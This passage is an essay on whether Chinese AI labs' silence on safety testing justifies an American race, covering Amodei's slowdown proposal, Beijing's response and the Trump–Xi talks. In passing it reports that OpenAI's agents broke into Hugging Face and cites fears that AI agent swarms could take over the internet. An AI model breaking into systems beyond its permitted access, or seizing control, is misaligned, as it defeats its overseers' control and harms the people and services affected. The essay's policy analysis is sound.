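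The earlier steps are easier to find among researchers and lawmakers. SemiAnalysis published its count of missing safety results in a study titled *Beijing will not pace the frontier*, which is a prediction about the Chinese government. In November, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote that Chinese developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". If they are right, it is easier to treat a company's conduct as evidence of the government's plans. No official seems to have made the whole argument in one place, so the version above is partly a reconstruction.

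### How much silence can prove

The premise that Chinese labs publish nothing was nearly true of DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu in the summer of 2026, at least for plans to control superintelligence. By December it was a poor description of their work on frontier risk, since DeepSeek had published a risk policy. Tencent, which is not one of the four, had published an 81-page system card for Hy4 that included independent evaluations of frontier risks, according to Thorbecke.

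The premise also depends on whether one counts releases or developers. SemiAnalysis found safety results for 3.6% of releases. But *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports Concordia AI's finding that five of China's ten leading developers had published safety results with at least one release over the past year. Both figures can be right, but someone who hears only the first might wrongly conclude that almost no Chinese company does safety testing.

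Silence may prove little about whether a lab tests its models, as an invented example shows. Suppose we start by giving a Chinese lab a 50% chance of testing its models for frontier risk. Suppose also that labs that test stay silent 80% of the time, while labs that don't test stay silent 99% of the time and otherwise publish a claim not based on any test. The lab's silence would then lower our estimate from 50% to about 45%.

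In a hypothetical group of 200 such labs, 100 test their models and 100 don't. Of the labs that test, 80 are silent, as are 99 of those that don't. That makes 179 silent labs, 80 of which test their models. This is about 45%, only five points lower than the 50% estimate before taking silence into account.

Other assumptions give very different answers. In each row below, labs that don't test still stay silent 99% of the time.

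| Starting estimate that a lab tests | How often labs that test stay silent | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 45% |
| 50% | 50% | 34% |
| 50% | 10% | 9% |
| 10% | 80% | 8% |

If labs that test almost always publish, silence is strong evidence that a lab hasn't tested. California's SB 53 makes this roughly true of large American developers, so if one of them published nothing, outsiders could reasonably suspect that it had nothing to show. No Chinese rule requires publication. DeepSeek reportedly ran frontier tests in 2025 and kept the results private, and Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute that it had an unpublished plan. Two cases can't establish the 80% figure, but they make 10% hard to believe for the period before autumn 2026.

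The last row describes someone who already doubted that Chinese labs test anything. This person ends up at 8%, but had nearly all of that doubt before anyone looked for a publication.

The hundreds of releases without results in SemiAnalysis's count are also much weaker evidence than their number suggests, because a lab with a settled habit of not publishing will produce ten silent releases as easily as one. If the lab instead made a fresh decision each time about whether to publish, ten silent releases would lower the estimate from 50% to about 11%.

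These estimates should change as Chinese labs publish more. A lab that tests its models has less reason to withhold the results once its rivals publish theirs, so a lab that still publishes nothing in 2027 will deserve more suspicion than it did in 2025.

A lab can also test for hacking skills without doing any work on controlling superintelligence. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American economics think tank, told Thompson that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers that can borrow American labs' work on security and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). If he is right, the claim that Chinese labs do little work on superintelligence safety is partly true, though the labs may see this as saving effort rather than accepting a danger.

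### What a government would agree to

Even if a Chinese lab did no safety work, that would be weak evidence about whether Beijing would agree to slow down. A company decides what to publish with its regulators, investors and customers in mind. A government considering an agreement has to ask whether the other side would keep its word, how anyone could check, and whether the terms would leave its own country behind.

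A government's position on AI can differ sharply from what its country's companies publish about safety. Chinese companies had published very little when Xi Jinping said in July that AI must stay under human control. In November, Trump came out against global AI rules, even though American companies had published a great deal.

Governments could also agree to much less than a slowdown. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practices on matters such as cyber threats and weapons-related misuse, leaving out export controls and open-source policy. China wanted something similar before the September talks, seeking technical engagement rather than political talks, according to Quartz (2026).

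A slowdown would require far more, because each side would need to know what the other was training. The companies' silence matters more here because inspectors would have few earlier results to check a secretive lab's claims against. So the silence is better evidence that an agreement would be hard to verify than that China would refuse one.

### Amodei's proposal and Beijing's reply

The two governments' positions became clearer after 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive published an essay calling for slower progress. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei did not ask companies to stop training models, but to take enough time to make them safe and let outsiders confirm it. The plan has three parts:

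- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the essay. The Straits Times reports that Amodei told CBS News the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down.

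*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the essay also asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. Amodei was thus asking China to cooperate while also wanting to restrict its computing power.

Chinese officials focused on the restrictions. The commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony", Stan reports. The *Global Times* called it a "Cold War playbook" and said its real aim was to curb China's AI development. The foreign ministry warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

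These replies reject Amodei's terms, but they are poor evidence that Beijing thinks advanced AI is safe. The governance framework that TC260 released that same week covers autonomous agents and recursive self-improvement, two of Amodei's concerns. Researcher Gabriel Wagner told reporters there was "more common ground than people might assume". Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia was more pessimistic, saying China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms. Su and Wagner could both be right, since Beijing might fear advanced AI and still refuse an American company's plan for slowing it.

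### From Washington to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Washington less than two weeks later and agreed to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, for AI in general. Despite its name, the dialogue could therefore cover only ordinary chatbots. It was also unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel.

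White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Thorbecke calls this "the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation".

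That is a fair judgement if the aim was to slow AI development, since a country could keep people in charge of its weapons and still train models as fast as it liked. But the meeting does not support the claim that China is the only obstacle to an agreement. At least in public, Xi asked for more coordination than Trump was willing to accept, though asking committed him to little and he offered no limit on Chinese training either.

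### Suspicion of American motives

Chinese companies may have another reason to stay quiet if they believe American talk of safety is really about holding China back. Many people around them believe this. Thorbecke describes a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology. The United States has given some grounds for this suspicion. It tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

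The suspicion has spread to engineers. In September, Zhang found users of the Chinese sites Zhihu and Xiaohongshu calling Anthropic "techno-fascist" and dismissing Amodei's warnings as alarmism. Zhang thinks Chinese observers underestimate how sincerely Americans like Amodei hold their beliefs. One Chinese acquaintance in the field heard Amodei's case for export controls explained and could hardly believe he had no other motive.

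Suspicion could discourage publication because a Chinese executive might not want to sound like Amodei, or might see safety standards as a way for American companies to protect their sales. According to Stan, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out in the *Global Times* that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

Bad test results are also useful to American lawmakers. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner cite the hacking ability of Zhipu's newest open-weight model in their case against Chinese AI. They relied on tests by an American developer and an American government agency, but another Chinese company could easily conclude that publishing its own worrying results would help its opponents. American race arguments that draw on Chinese labs' silence may therefore help prolong it.

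Suspicion only partly explains the silence. It was very strong in China in September, yet Moonshot, Tencent, Alibaba and DeepSeek all took public steps on safety within the next three months. Thorbecke reports that Tang Jie of Zhipu called for international cooperation on recursive self-improvement so that it would be safe "for all the world". Suspicion probably better explains why Chinese companies avoid endorsing a slowdown than why they did not publish test results in earlier years.

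### The House committees' case for distrust

Distrust of China can rest on evidence other than the labs' silence. The House committees spent about seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese open-weight models, and requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the output of American models and copy their abilities. If that is right, American officials would be foolish to rely on those companies' unverified promises.

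The committees also describe dangers that already exist. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack programs about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. Around the end of September, an attacker breached several South Korean banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

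SemiAnalysis found that Chinese rules require no dangerous-capability evaluation and that few of the texts it reviewed by Chinese officials mentioned frontier risk. These findings strengthen the race argument, because an American negotiator could reasonably doubt that officials who so rarely discuss the danger would accept burdensome limits to prevent it.

This evidence strongly supports demanding verification and treating Chinese open-weight models with care, but it gives weaker support to the claim that China would never slow down. The committees were mainly studying American dependence on Chinese software, and a company that copies its rivals' models could still obey an order from Beijing to pause.

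### China's change of mind on climate

Chan thinks Chinese policy could change, as it did on climate. For years, Chinese negotiators resisted binding emissions cuts and argued that rich countries should act first. Some Chinese commentators alleged a "low-carbon conspiracy" (低碳阴谋) in which the West was using climate change to hold back China's growth, a charge much like the one against Amodei.

Chan traces the change to a 2006 study by twelve Chinese government agencies, which found that climate change was already threatening China's ecosystems and food supply. In 2011 the government made clean technology a central part of its five-year plan, and the talk of a conspiracy stopped, perhaps partly because of censorship. In Chan's account, Chinese leaders acted once they saw climate change as a problem for China.

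Thorbecke sees signs of a similar change on AI. Researchers at a Fudan-linked lab in Shanghai could already measure early ingredients of loss of control in five prominent open-weight models. An official at China's economic planning agency said that no company, industry or country could handle AI safety alone. Thorbecke also argues that a government so concerned with control has little reason to tolerate machines it might not be able to control.

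The climate parallel has two weaknesses. Clean technology gave China new industries and less dependence on imported oil, while slowing AI would mean giving up growth that officials want. Climate policy also changed slowly. Five years passed between the 2006 study and the 2011 plan, whereas Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet. Chan and Thorbecke make a good case that China may regulate its own labs more strictly, but it is harder to get from stricter regulation to an agreement with the United States to slow down.

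### Can the United States slow down alone?

The race argument's final step depends on the size of the American lead. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible gap at up to nine months. If American developers worked at half speed for a year while Chinese developers continued at full speed, a nine-month lead would shrink to three months. If the Americans stopped for that year, they would be three months behind. In cyberattack, where the House committees' example suggests a gap of about five months, China would be slightly ahead after a year of American work at half speed.

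This arithmetic assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. The House committees believe it largely does, because Chinese developers copy American models. If so, slower American progress would leave them less to copy. They could still catch up with existing models, so their dependence would do more to keep them from overtaking the United States than to keep them from narrowing its lead.

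People also disagree about how much losing the lead would matter. Sheehan told Thompson that the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would gain by slowing down together but each is tempted to race. However, he doubts that superintelligence would give China a decisive advantage, and says that nuclear security specialists find the idea hard to accept. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in AI models would lead to military domination.

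Amodei accepts much of the race argument but still wants to slow down. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a full pause infeasible and undesirable, and again proposed coordination with China alongside export controls. The controls are meant to preserve a lead large enough for American companies to take more care. But they are also what Beijing objects to most, so they make a joint slowdown less likely even though they make it safer for America to slow down alone.

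The race argument also assumes that the United States would slow down if China did. Trump has called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax", and officials in his administration reject international control of AI. They have given little sign that they would accept a Chinese offer to slow down. American companies also compete with one another, and Thorbecke thinks this competition has been fiercer than the one with China since ChatGPT appeared.

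Even someone who accepts the whole race argument has no good reason to skip safety tests. If testing costs as little as Astral Codex Ten estimates, American companies can do it without giving up their lead.
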